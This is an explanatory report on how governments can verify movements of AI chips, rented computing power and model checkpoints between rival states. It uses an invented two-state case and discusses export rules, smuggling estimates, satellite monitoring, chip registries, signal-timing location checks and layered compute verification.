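# Verifying transfers of AI chips, computing power and model checkpoints between rival states

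## What can move between rival states and why it alarms them

Verifying AI transfers means finding out what has happened when a rival state's AI hardware, rented computing power or trained models cross a border or go to an unannounced site. The task draws on export control, arms-control inspection, intelligence work and computer security. It is difficult mainly because the same equipment can serve a hospital or an air force, so a government that detects a transfer still knows little about its purpose. A government that guesses wrong may ignore a real threat or attack a neighbour that was only making a backup.

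### Chips, compute, weights and checkpoints

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. Operators usually install them by the thousand in data centres, with the power lines and cooling plant needed to run them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had identified the facilities that house 15% of them.

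Compute is the computing power available for AI, whether a state holds the chips itself or rents time on someone else's. Outsiders can monitor compute more easily than any other ingredient of AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons: developers cannot do without it, the hardware fills large buildings, owners can withhold it, engineers can measure it, and few companies make it or hold much of it. TSMC alone manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

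A large model is in effect a very long formula with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the formula gives useful outputs, and the resulting values are the model's weights. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without repeating or paying for the training.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Developers save checkpoints throughout training in case a machine fails, and they often include the extra data that the training software needs to resume where it stopped. The holder of a checkpoint with this data can continue the original training run, while the weights alone are enough to run the model and adapt it.

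An owner who sends chips to another city no longer has them in the first, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original file where it was. Chips and models also differ in how easily a rival can assess them. The UN board treats compute as measurable, while Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles" and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. These claims are compatible because a government can estimate how many processors its rival owns and still have a poor idea of what the models on them can do.

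### Three kinds of transfer

A transfer is any movement of chips, checkpoints or access to compute across a border or to a site the rival did not know about.

Shipping chips is the most familiar kind of transfer, and how easily it can be done in secret depends partly on the hardware's design. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes standalone processors such as Nvidia's H100 and H200 as portable enough to smuggle, and the Cerebras WSE-3, a processor made from a whole silicon wafer, as much harder to steal.

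Renting compute moves no hardware. A customer in one country sends programs and data to chips in another and receives the results. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this "remote access" as using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity there. Remote access became a large business in the mid-2020s. US export rules barred companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the leading importers of AI chips.

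The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers those rules, had earlier advised that they did not cover selling computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the user. It changed course with a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule sets its threshold in "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than 12 million points of remote compute to companies based in China and certain other countries. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), separate sites networked into a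 single pool count together.

Chips already in place can also fall under the rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs a new authorisation if it later starts renting its covered chips to such customers above the threshold. The hardware may therefore arrive openly, and the transfer that worries a rival may happen years later, when a new customer logs in.

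Copying a checkpoint is the hardest kind of transfer to detect, and the law on it is unsettled. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) traces how US export controls expanded from chips in October 2022 to the weights of the most advanced closed models in a January 2025 framework, and then to licence requirements on particular models. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the 2025 framework, including its general control on weights. A model's abilities can also spread without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

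### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. State A and State B are rivals with no agreement on AI. State B has publicly declared a data centre, though no treaty obliged it to. Over several weeks, 20,000 AI chips leave this data centre for a site that B has never announced. A checkpoint of a one-trillion-parameter model goes to the same site.

Each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, so the new site's 20,000 chips need 30 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, or one kilowatt each, so this case assumes about 50 percent more power per chip.

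The checkpoint is small by comparison. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights take up two terabytes. A connection of ten gigabits per second would transfer them in under half an hour, and a pocket-sized drive would hold them. Including the data needed to resume training could make the checkpoint several times larger, but the drives holding it would still fit in a briefcase.

State B's 20,000 chips are about a tenth of one percent of the world's stock. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls a use of compute "large-scale" when it amounts to what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, and State B's chips could easily pass that mark. But the paper also notes that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, so State B's new site would probably struggle to train a leading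 model from scratch.

The site could, however, run many copies of a finished model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two terabytes of weights would fill 25 of them. With 32 chips per copy to allow for working space, hardware of that type could hold about 600 copies at once, each answering many requests. The combination of chips and checkpoint ought to interest State A because the site could be at work soon after the power comes on.

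State A sees only part of this. Its satellites photograph lorries at the declared data centre, but it loses track of them on the road. It also notices that the site is using less power. Satellites cannot photograph the copying of the checkpoint, and A has no firm evidence that it took place. A also does not know whether B's government ordered the move or the data centre's owner decided on it alone.

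### Six explanations

State A has to tell apart at least six accounts of what it has seen.

- Trade. The owner has sold or leased the chips, or has found a site with cheaper power. Brookings describes governments that compete for data centres with abundant energy, quick permits and subsidies, so a move for purely commercial reasons would be unremarkable.
- Backup against attack or disaster. An operator that fears fire or missiles may keep spare chips and a second copy of its model elsewhere, and has good reason to keep the address quiet. After Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in March 2026, such a precaution hardly needs a sinister motive.
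- Smuggling for commercial use. A broker may be diverting the chips to a buyer who could not get them lawfully. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) separates well-resourced entities linked to a state from commercial buyers who hide behind shell companies, and separates both from firms that exist mainly to broker forbidden sales. If a broker is responsible, B's government may know no more than A does.
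- Theft. Brookings counts foreign intelligence services and insiders among those who might steal weights from a data centre. State B could be the thief, if the model came from a company in A. It could equally be the victim, if someone has carried off a copy of B's own model.
- A secret state project. B's government may want to train or run an advanced model where no one can watch, whether to gain a lead or to protect the work from sabotage.
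- Military deployment. B's armed forces may intend to use the model for planning, intelligence or cyber operations. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats attacks on data centres that train and serve military AI as plausible, and compares them with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists.

Several of these can be true at once. A ministry might buy smuggled chips for a secret project, and an army might keep a backup of a model it already uses. State A cares most about whether the movement is hostile preparation, meaning steps that make an attack or a coercive bid for dominance possible. A secret project or a military deployment could be hostile preparation, but either could also be defensive, since a government that expects sabotage will hide even a project that threatens nobody.

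Concealment also leads to mistakes. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a state that wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has started to hide its work. In the invented case, B's silence about the new site could mislead A in the same way, even if the site holds only spare equipment.

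### Preemptive and preventive attack

If State A concludes the worst, it may consider striking first, either preemptively or preventively. A state attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to strike, as A would if it bombed the new site because it expected B to launch an attack from there within days. A preventive attack aims to stop a future shift in power when no strike is believed imminent. A would be acting preventively if it bombed the site because B's models might give B an advantage A couldn't counter in two years.

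Preemption depends on signs that the rival will attack soon, such as forces going on alert, while prevention depends on a forecast of what the rival will be able to do and how it will behave once it can. A shipment of chips mostly informs that forecast. By itself, it is weak evidence that an attack is days away.

Most of the literature on war over AI concerns preventive war. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or exceed human abilities across most mental work) could tempt states to fight to secure its advantages or deny them to a rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make preventive war less likely by reassuring adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to trample them.

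In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals threaten to sabotage any AI project that could upset the balance between them, even if the target is not preparing an attack. They deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities and compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the threat is supposed to keep the peace. A critical essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, nonetheless classes MAIM among "threats of preventive war". On the definitions above, that is correct, because carrying out the threat would be a preventive act.

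This literature covers preemption more briefly. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would put its nuclear deterrent at risk. Rendall and colleagues point out that this fear could make states quick to attack in a crisis even if it were unfounded. Arguments about one kind of attack do not carry over to the other, so a warning about preventive war is not evidence that chip movements will set off a preemptive one.

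### Where there may be no rule to break

Researchers have designed AI verification mainly to check compliance. Baker and colleagues define it as "checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules". In their scheme, a "Prover" declares how it uses its large-scale compute, and a "Verifier" checks that the declared uses follow the rules and that there are no undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise start from an international agreement and ask how its members could find capacity outside the agreed controls.

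State A has no such starting point. B never promised to announce its data centres, so an unannounced one is not a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that under an agreement, the Verifier could presume that a party which refuses to cooperate has something to hide, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Without an agreement, a refusal means much less, since few governments would open a data centre to a rival just because it asked.

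Export controls provide some rules, and these may apply to State B's chips, since the US rules cover some transfers within a country as well as exports. But they are one state's law, and B has not agreed to them. Their content can also be disputed. BIS now maintains that its older restrictions already covered some of the renting that many companies had thought was lawful. A breach would show that somebody had evaded a licence, but that could be a commercial smuggler or an army, and full compliance would not show that the purpose was peaceful.

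Verification tools remain useful to State A because a method for locating chips works whether or not a treaty requires their owner to report them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says verification can also build confidence, as well as catch violators, by letting a party show what it is doing without revealing its secrets. Building confidence is closer to what A and B need, but it requires B to want to be believed.

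As of late 2026, the United States has just extended its controls on shipped chips to cover rented computing power, and data centres have been attacked in a war. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents.

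## Finding chips that have moved

State A knows that lorries left the declared data centre and wants to know where the chips are now. It can start with methods that need nothing from State B, such as buying trade records or photographing buildings. The most precise methods require B or its companies to report their chips, admit inspectors or let the chips respond to a signal.

### Trade records, informants and hidden trackers

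Customs declarations and sales invoices are cheap evidence and are most useful at borders. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit, mapped the routes by which restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that C4ADS traced $13.4 million worth of chips that passed through Vietnam, India, Malaysia and other countries between 2022 and 2025. At $30,000 a chip, that is fewer than 450 chips. The true number is probably far higher, because C4ADS counted only chips that the paperwork named, and some valuable shipments had no weight or freight cost on record.

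The paperwork can also be false. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that US authorities arrested a man on 1 October 2026 on charges of sending more than $300 million of servers to China with documents that named Malaysia and Singapore instead. Sellers often don't know who the final buyer is. Nvidia's chief executive told a US Senate committee that smuggled chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

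In the invented case, if the new site is inside B, the lorries crossed no border, so customs has no record of them. Older import records still help A a little, because they show which chips B's companies bought abroad and roughly how many. A can use them to estimate the most the new site could hold, though they leave out any chips made in B's own factories.

Informants can supply information that isn't in any document. A driver knows the delivery address, an engineer may know whether anyone copied the checkpoint, and someone in a ministry might know the purpose of the transfer. But informants lie and guess, and B's intelligence service may have sent them. Many also come forward late, describing earlier deals only after the police have caught them.

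A state can also hide a tracker in the cargo. US authorities have done this with shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The method suits a government that can reach the crates before they leave. State A would have needed an agent inside B's data centre, and if B had found the tracker, it would have learned exactly what A was watching.

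### How many chips slip past

Estimates of smuggling into China give some idea of how much these methods miss. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The article does not name the estimate, but two published ones fit. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 466,000 chips, with a 90% range from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. The analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated 452,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit of computing power in which one newer chip counts as more than one H100. Epoch AI's figure in that unit is about 660,000, roughly a third of all China's AI compute.

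Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. On the export side, its researchers listed public allegations of chips leaving the lawful supply chain, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total for claims that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then increased it for smuggling that nobody noticed. The second adjustment matters most. The true total is a quarter larger than the observed total if investigators catch 80% of smuggling, and ten times as large if they catch 10%. Epoch AI's central guess is that they catch 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

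On the Chinese side, the researchers multiplied the number of grey-market vendors (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added a share for buyers who bypass such vendors. They drew random values from all these ranges many times to see how the totals varied. The export side gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the Chinese side about 700,000. This rough agreement gives the estimates some support, but less than it appears to, because some of the same chips are probably in both sets of evidence.

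Two cases account for most of the alleged diversions. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, which Epoch AI estimates at about 80,000 chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported another 50,000 chips that Nvidia did not find in Megaspeed's data centres. Both quantities exceed the 20,000 chips in the invented case.

Nvidia disputes that the problem is large. It has said that the diversion found in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent, and called it a drop in the bucket compared with China's domestic compute. But court cases involve only smugglers who have been caught, so the figure can't show how many haven't been. The company no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, quotes its chief executive conceding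 on 3 December that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

### Satellites, heat and electricity

National technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence, are a state's own ways of watching another without needing its consent. They are better at finding buildings than at following cargo. At eight chips to a server, State B's 20,000 chips fill 2,500 servers. If a lorry carries 50 servers, moving them all takes 50 loads, or about ten a week over five weeks. Any large data centre might have that much ordinary traffic.

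The destination is easier to find than the lorries. It needs 30 megawatts, about as much as 25,000 American homes use on average, so it must have a substation and rows of cooling units that a satellite can photograph. Almost all of that electricity ends up as heat, which an infrared camera can pick up at the cooling units. A can also tell from the heat whether the machines are running, which a photograph of the building can't show, but spare chips in a warehouse give off no heat.

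Neither kind of image identifies the machines, and a cryptocurrency mine of the same size would look much like them. B could also put the chips beside an aluminium smelter that already draws hundreds of megawatts, or divide them among ten sites of three megawatts each. Researchers working from public information had located only 15% of the world's frontier chips (discussed in the first section). A government with its own satellites and agents should do better, but it would still have to search a whole country for a fairly ordinary building.

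A can check power use at the old site. A drop of 30 megawatts would match the departure of all 20,000 chips. A drop of ten megawatts would suggest that fewer chips left or that B has refilled some of the racks. But power use also falls when customers leave or operators shut down machines for repair, and B could hide the change by running other equipment in the empty halls.

Careless operators sometimes reveal their chips over the internet. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that the security firm Lava read monitoring pages that needed no password and found 4,724 Nvidia processors at internet addresses that appeared to be in China, including 32 of the restricted B300 model. Lava warned that traffic can pass through a Chinese address while the hardware is elsewhere, and that its finding did not establish any breach of export controls. A government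 hiding a site would presumably not leave such pages open.

A finished model can also carry traces of the chips used to make it. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* reports that the researcher Will Depue studied the random numbers that fill a model before training begins. Their arrangement depends partly on the type of chip, and some of it survives training. Depue exactly reproduced 445 rows of the starting values of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model, on a B300, but could not do so on an older H100. He also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right each time. This is good evidence of which type of chip a developer used, but it doesn't show where the chip was, since the developer may have rented it abroad.

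### Registries and site visits

A chip registry lists each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners must report any sale or move. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed a partial version in which BIS would require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. If State B's chips were in a registry that State A could read, either the owner would report the new address, or an inspector who found the racks empty would have proof of an unreported move.

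Without a registry, A could assemble part of one from its own chip makers' sales records. The Megaspeed case began with a similar check, which compared the company's imports with the chips at its sites. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The missing 50,000 might be in China, in storage, or somewhere the count did not cover. Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having been smuggled, and Nvidia says it has found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed.

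Inspectors traditionally check such a list by visiting the site and comparing the serial numbers of the chips in the racks with the records. A visit to State B's declared data centre would quickly show whether 20,000 chips were missing. It would not help inspectors find the new site unless the staff told them where the chips had gone, because they need an address to visit.

Hosts can also deceive inspectors. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes companies passing audits with replica servers that do not work, while the real chips are elsewhere. Inspectors can detect this by switching the machines on and running a calculation. A host who moves the chips the following week, or refuses the visit, is harder to deal with. The Korea Times reports that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of its shipments were blocked. A company can respond to a refusal by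 ending sales, but State A can threaten to do so only if its own firms make B's chips.

### Timing a signal from the chip

Location verification uses a chip itself to check where it is. Satellite navigation works poorly for this because the signals are weak indoors and easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how quickly the chip responds to a message.

1. The verifier sets up servers, called landmarks, at places it knows exactly.
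2. A landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance.
4. The landmark stops the clock, halves the time and multiplies by 200 kilometres per millisecond, the approximate speed of light in optical fibre. A round trip of 10 milliseconds means at most 5 each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres.
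5. The verifier draws a circle of that radius around the landmark. With several landmarks, the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

Cables rarely run straight, and network equipment delays messages, so a chip usually seems farther away than it is. An operator can also add delay on purpose. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove that the chip is far away, but a quick one proves that it is near, because no signal can travel faster than light.

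Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Singapore when it is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A landmark in Singapore sends the chip a random number. The signal takes at least 13 milliseconds each way, so the reply can't arrive in less than 26 milliseconds. A chip in Singapore could answer in one or two. If the verifier requires a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip in Shenzhen will always fail.

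The failure does not prove that the chip has left Singapore, because a chip on a congested network there might also take 26 milliseconds to reply. If the chip replied within one millisecond to a second landmark in Hong Kong, which is next to Shenzhen, the verifier would know that it was within 100 kilometres of Hong Kong and not in Singapore. The smuggler can prevent this by delaying all replies to Hong Kong. The chip then seems far from both cities, and the verifier knows that something is wrong but not where the chip is.

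A cut-off of 10 milliseconds covers Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta as well as Singapore, so a chip could move between three countries and still pass. A cautious verifier would allow for radio links and newer hollow fibres, which carry signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. Even at that speed, the fastest possible reply from Shenzhen would take about 17 milliseconds, which is too slow to pass.

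A smuggler might do better by extracting the chip's key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that this may be possible for somebody with physical access to the chip. A small computer in Singapore could then use the key to answer for the chip while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by tiny differences in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. Their prototype recognised up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small tests.

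### Chips that do not answer

A chip can respond only when it has power and a network connection. State B's chips could not respond while they were on the lorries, and they won't be able to until somebody installs them. Even then they may not respond, because military and other sensitive sites often have no internet connection, and any operator can block the messages at the edge of its network.

A chip can therefore fall silent for many innocent reasons. It may have failed, or be sitting in a storeroom as a spare. The number of silent chips and the timing help A distinguish these cases from a move. If 5% of chips break down in a year, a fleet of 20,000 loses about 20 every week, so 20 silent chips are not evidence of a move. If all 20,000 fell silent within a few weeks while lorries were leaving the building, they would almost certainly have been moved. A would already suspect this from its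 satellite images. The signals would add a better count and perhaps the serial numbers, but not the chips' new location.

### CSET's comparison of the methods

The most thorough comparison of these tools is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They wanted to know which methods would help the United States enforce its export controls. In his interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise said they reviewed five categories: physical inspections, postal inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four requirements. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

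The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find in each one. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. CSET concludes that the best system would probably rely on timing and add a few inspections, which are especially useful for following up a suspicious result. The team also says timing has serious limitations and nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

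These results apply only loosely to the invented case. The team studied chips that American companies sell abroad, where the seller can make tracking a condition of sale. State A cannot impose that condition on chips that B made itself or bought before anyone required tracking.

### Objections, Nvidia's requirement and the Chip Security Act

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed compulsory tracking as new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a US congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the tracking bill, has said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. According to Infobae, he added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Independent experts also told Reuters that the technology was readily available.

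Some critics fear that a tracker could become a back door for spying. The CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for the bill, replies that the software would confirm only the chip's approximate region and could not access its data or calculations. A foreign buyer would still have to trust that the software did only what it was meant to do.

A more basic objection, published by Tech Policy Press, is that a chip's location means little without context. A processor in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is sound, though supporters can answer that location is only meant to give investigators a lead. It matters more to State A than to a customs officer. Finding a chip in the wrong country may be enough to start an export case, but State A needs to know what the chip is for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*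 treats verifying a chip's location, user and use as separate tasks, and signal timing deals only with location.

Nvidia had meanwhile built its own tracking tool. Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* described it in December 2025 as optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026 the company made the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some customers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement applies to certain specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States. The tool will confirm which chips these providers have and where they are kept, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia will also visit sites after delivery.

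Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors, about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips. Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Congress may soon require tracking by law. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventory. According to The Standard, chip makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress still has to pass the package, which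 it has done every year for half a century.

The bill is also looser than the CSET team would like. It would accept inventory monitoring, which the team judged insecure, and, according to Infobae, companies' sworn statements. It would not let anyone switch off a chip that turned up in the wrong place. Foster plans a stricter proposal next year that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before they could operate.

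### Whether a rival would accept the evidence

China has already shown how a rival may react to chip tracking. Fortune (2025) reports that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that the company could track its chips and disable them remotely. The regulators also cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking on exported chips. Nvidia strongly denies that its chips contain back doors.

State B would have reason to distrust a tool made by A's companies. B could measure signal delays itself and run its own landmarks, but it would have to trust that the manufacturer had not kept copies of the chips' keys. A manufacturer with copies could forge a chip's answers, and A could then falsely claim to have found B's chips beside a missile base. Jointly controlled landmarks would make forgery harder, and hardware fingerprints recorded by engineers from both sides might too. Nobody has yet shown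 that such a system would satisfy two hostile governments.

B could still use the same tool to show that its remaining chips had not left the declared data centre, or that the missing ones were at a site it was willing to name. A would probably believe a result from a chip that its own companies had built, and the timing test is good at proving that a chip is where its owner says it is. To do this, B would have to run its rival's software and disclose the addresses of sites that A might one day target.

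A can believe its own evidence without B's agreement, but that agreement matters when A confronts B or asks other governments for support, because B can dismiss anything that only A's companies can check.

### What a smuggled chip says about intent

If A finds the chips and learns from their serial numbers that smugglers brought them into B, it has proof that somebody evaded export licensing, but much weaker evidence that B's government was involved. Chinese law, for example, does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States restricts, and Epoch AI cites a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. But C4ADS found that some institutions buying restricted chips had ties to the defence and intelligence sectors.

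Governments may also be divided or indifferent. Beijing officially discourages purchases of American AI chips, but its authorities reportedly often ignore the grey market, according to Tom's Hardware. An appliance maker and an army that can't buy chips lawfully may use the same broker and the same false papers, so smuggling is weak evidence of hostile preparation. The buyer's identity would be more useful to A, especially if a military unit had paid for the chips and had them sent directly to its base.

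## Checking what computing power is used for

State A may find the missing chips and still not know what they are being used for. A rack of AI chips looks the same whether it is training a new model or answering questions from a bank's customers. To learn more, A has to examine the work itself or get reliable information from somebody who can see it.

### Chips rented abroad

If B's companies leave their own chips where they are and rent 20,000 more from a data centre in a third country, no chip crosses a border. Customs officers would have nothing to inspect, and satellite photographs would show only a data centre that was already there.

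The US rule of November 2026 (introduced in the first section) is meant to control such rentals through the companies that sell the chips. Four racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips exceed its threshold, and 20,000 H100s would be about 26 times the threshold. According to National Law Review, a seller has to collect the results of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them, because a restricted company might otherwise rent through a spin-off. If the data centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

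Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that data centres already serving restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. A middleman who rents the chips and hands over only the finished model also needs one. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule covers remote access used to train or supply models for restricted companies.

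The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts a user sees, provided the company files a notice with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Applying that exemption properly requires checking what the chips are running, whereas most of the rule requires only knowing who the customer is. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the uses that worry the US government include weapons development and cyber-espionage. A list of customers and their owners would reveal these uses only if the customer were an obvious suspect.

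The data centre's operator knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It can also measure the electricity those chips use and the volume of data going in and out, but it may not be able to read the customer's program or data. Baker and colleagues describe a security feature called Confidential Computing, which lets customers run their work on rented machines without exposing it to the owner. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built versions of it or announced plans to. Some customers, such as hospitals, have good reason to want this protection, so using it is not suspicious in itself.

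A could still learn more about chips that B rents abroad than about chips inside B, because the host government might hand over the customer records. If A's companies supply the data centre, A can make the next shipment conditional on receiving those records.

### Declared and undeclared uses

Customer records don't show what a computation did. Baker and colleagues divide the checks on declared and undeclared uses, described in the first section, into four questions.

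Suppose B declares that it used its data centre in March to run a translation model. A has to confirm that this model produced the outputs B reports and that the agreement allows such a model. A must also check that B did not use any of the chips to train something else that month, and that B has no undeclared second data centre.

A government that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest part of a verification system, so Baker and colleagues treat the whole system's chance of catching a violation as roughly equal to that part's chance. In the invented case, the weakest part is the search for undeclared sites. Even with perfect monitoring of B's declared data centre, A would learn nothing about 20,000 chips that had left it.

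### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check what computing power is used for, which they call layers. One relies on the AI chips, two on devices that inspectors attach from outside, and three on people.

AI chips could record the jobs they run. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only if its system software is an approved version, and that software could sign a certificate for each job stating which model and data produced the result. This would give inspectors the most complete view, but they would have to trust chips that the other side owns and may have designed. Such features have a mixed security record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Engineers would need to build stronger features, find a way to check that a finished chip matches its published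 design, and persuade chip makers to adopt the result. Most hardware flaws are permanent, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps are separate devices that copy a sample of the data passing between servers or chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Engineers can fit them to existing machines, but the most thorough version must capture everything that passes between individual chips, which would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the chip. Researchers also lack software that can establish, from the traffic alone, that a cluster ran only the declared job. If the traffic is encrypted, inspectors cannot check it unless the inspected state shares the key.

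Sensors can measure a chip's power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Inspectors use the readings to estimate how much computing took place and compare it with what the declared jobs should have needed. If B declares work for 15,000 chips and the readings suggest that 20,000 were busy, B would have to explain the difference. These estimates are rough, so a small hidden job can fall within the margin of error. This layer still needs good predictions of how much power each kind of job should take, tamper-proof enclosures and tests for forged records. It might also need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

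The remaining layers depend on people with inside knowledge. Under a whistleblower programme, employees could see some of their employer's declarations and would meet inspectors regularly, so that anyone who knew a declaration was false could report it. Inspectors could also interview employees and look for contradictions. A's intelligence services could recruit sources and intercept messages without asking B. Large projects have many potential informants. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its first Gemini models. But B could weaken whistleblowing, interviews and espionage all at once by confining its secret work to a small, loyal and closely watched group, so these layers are less independent than they look.

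Baker and colleagues give no dates for when each layer will be ready. They think the three layers that rely on people could start soonest because these need little preparation or new technology. They expect the technical layers to "likely be circumventable" until researchers have made substantial progress. Ordinary site visits are also possible now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

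### Recording the traffic and rerunning the work

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers keep records of their training runs so that inspectors could rerun parts of them and see whether the results matched. Much of the later work on verification builds on this idea.

Naci Cankaya describes one of the most detailed recent versions in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research nonprofit. Cankaya designed it for two hostile states with excellent hackers and published it as a draft for other experts to correct. It depends on hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from data. Changing one letter of the data changes the code completely, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the data. If A holds the hash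 of B's file, B can keep the file secret but can't alter it later without A noticing.

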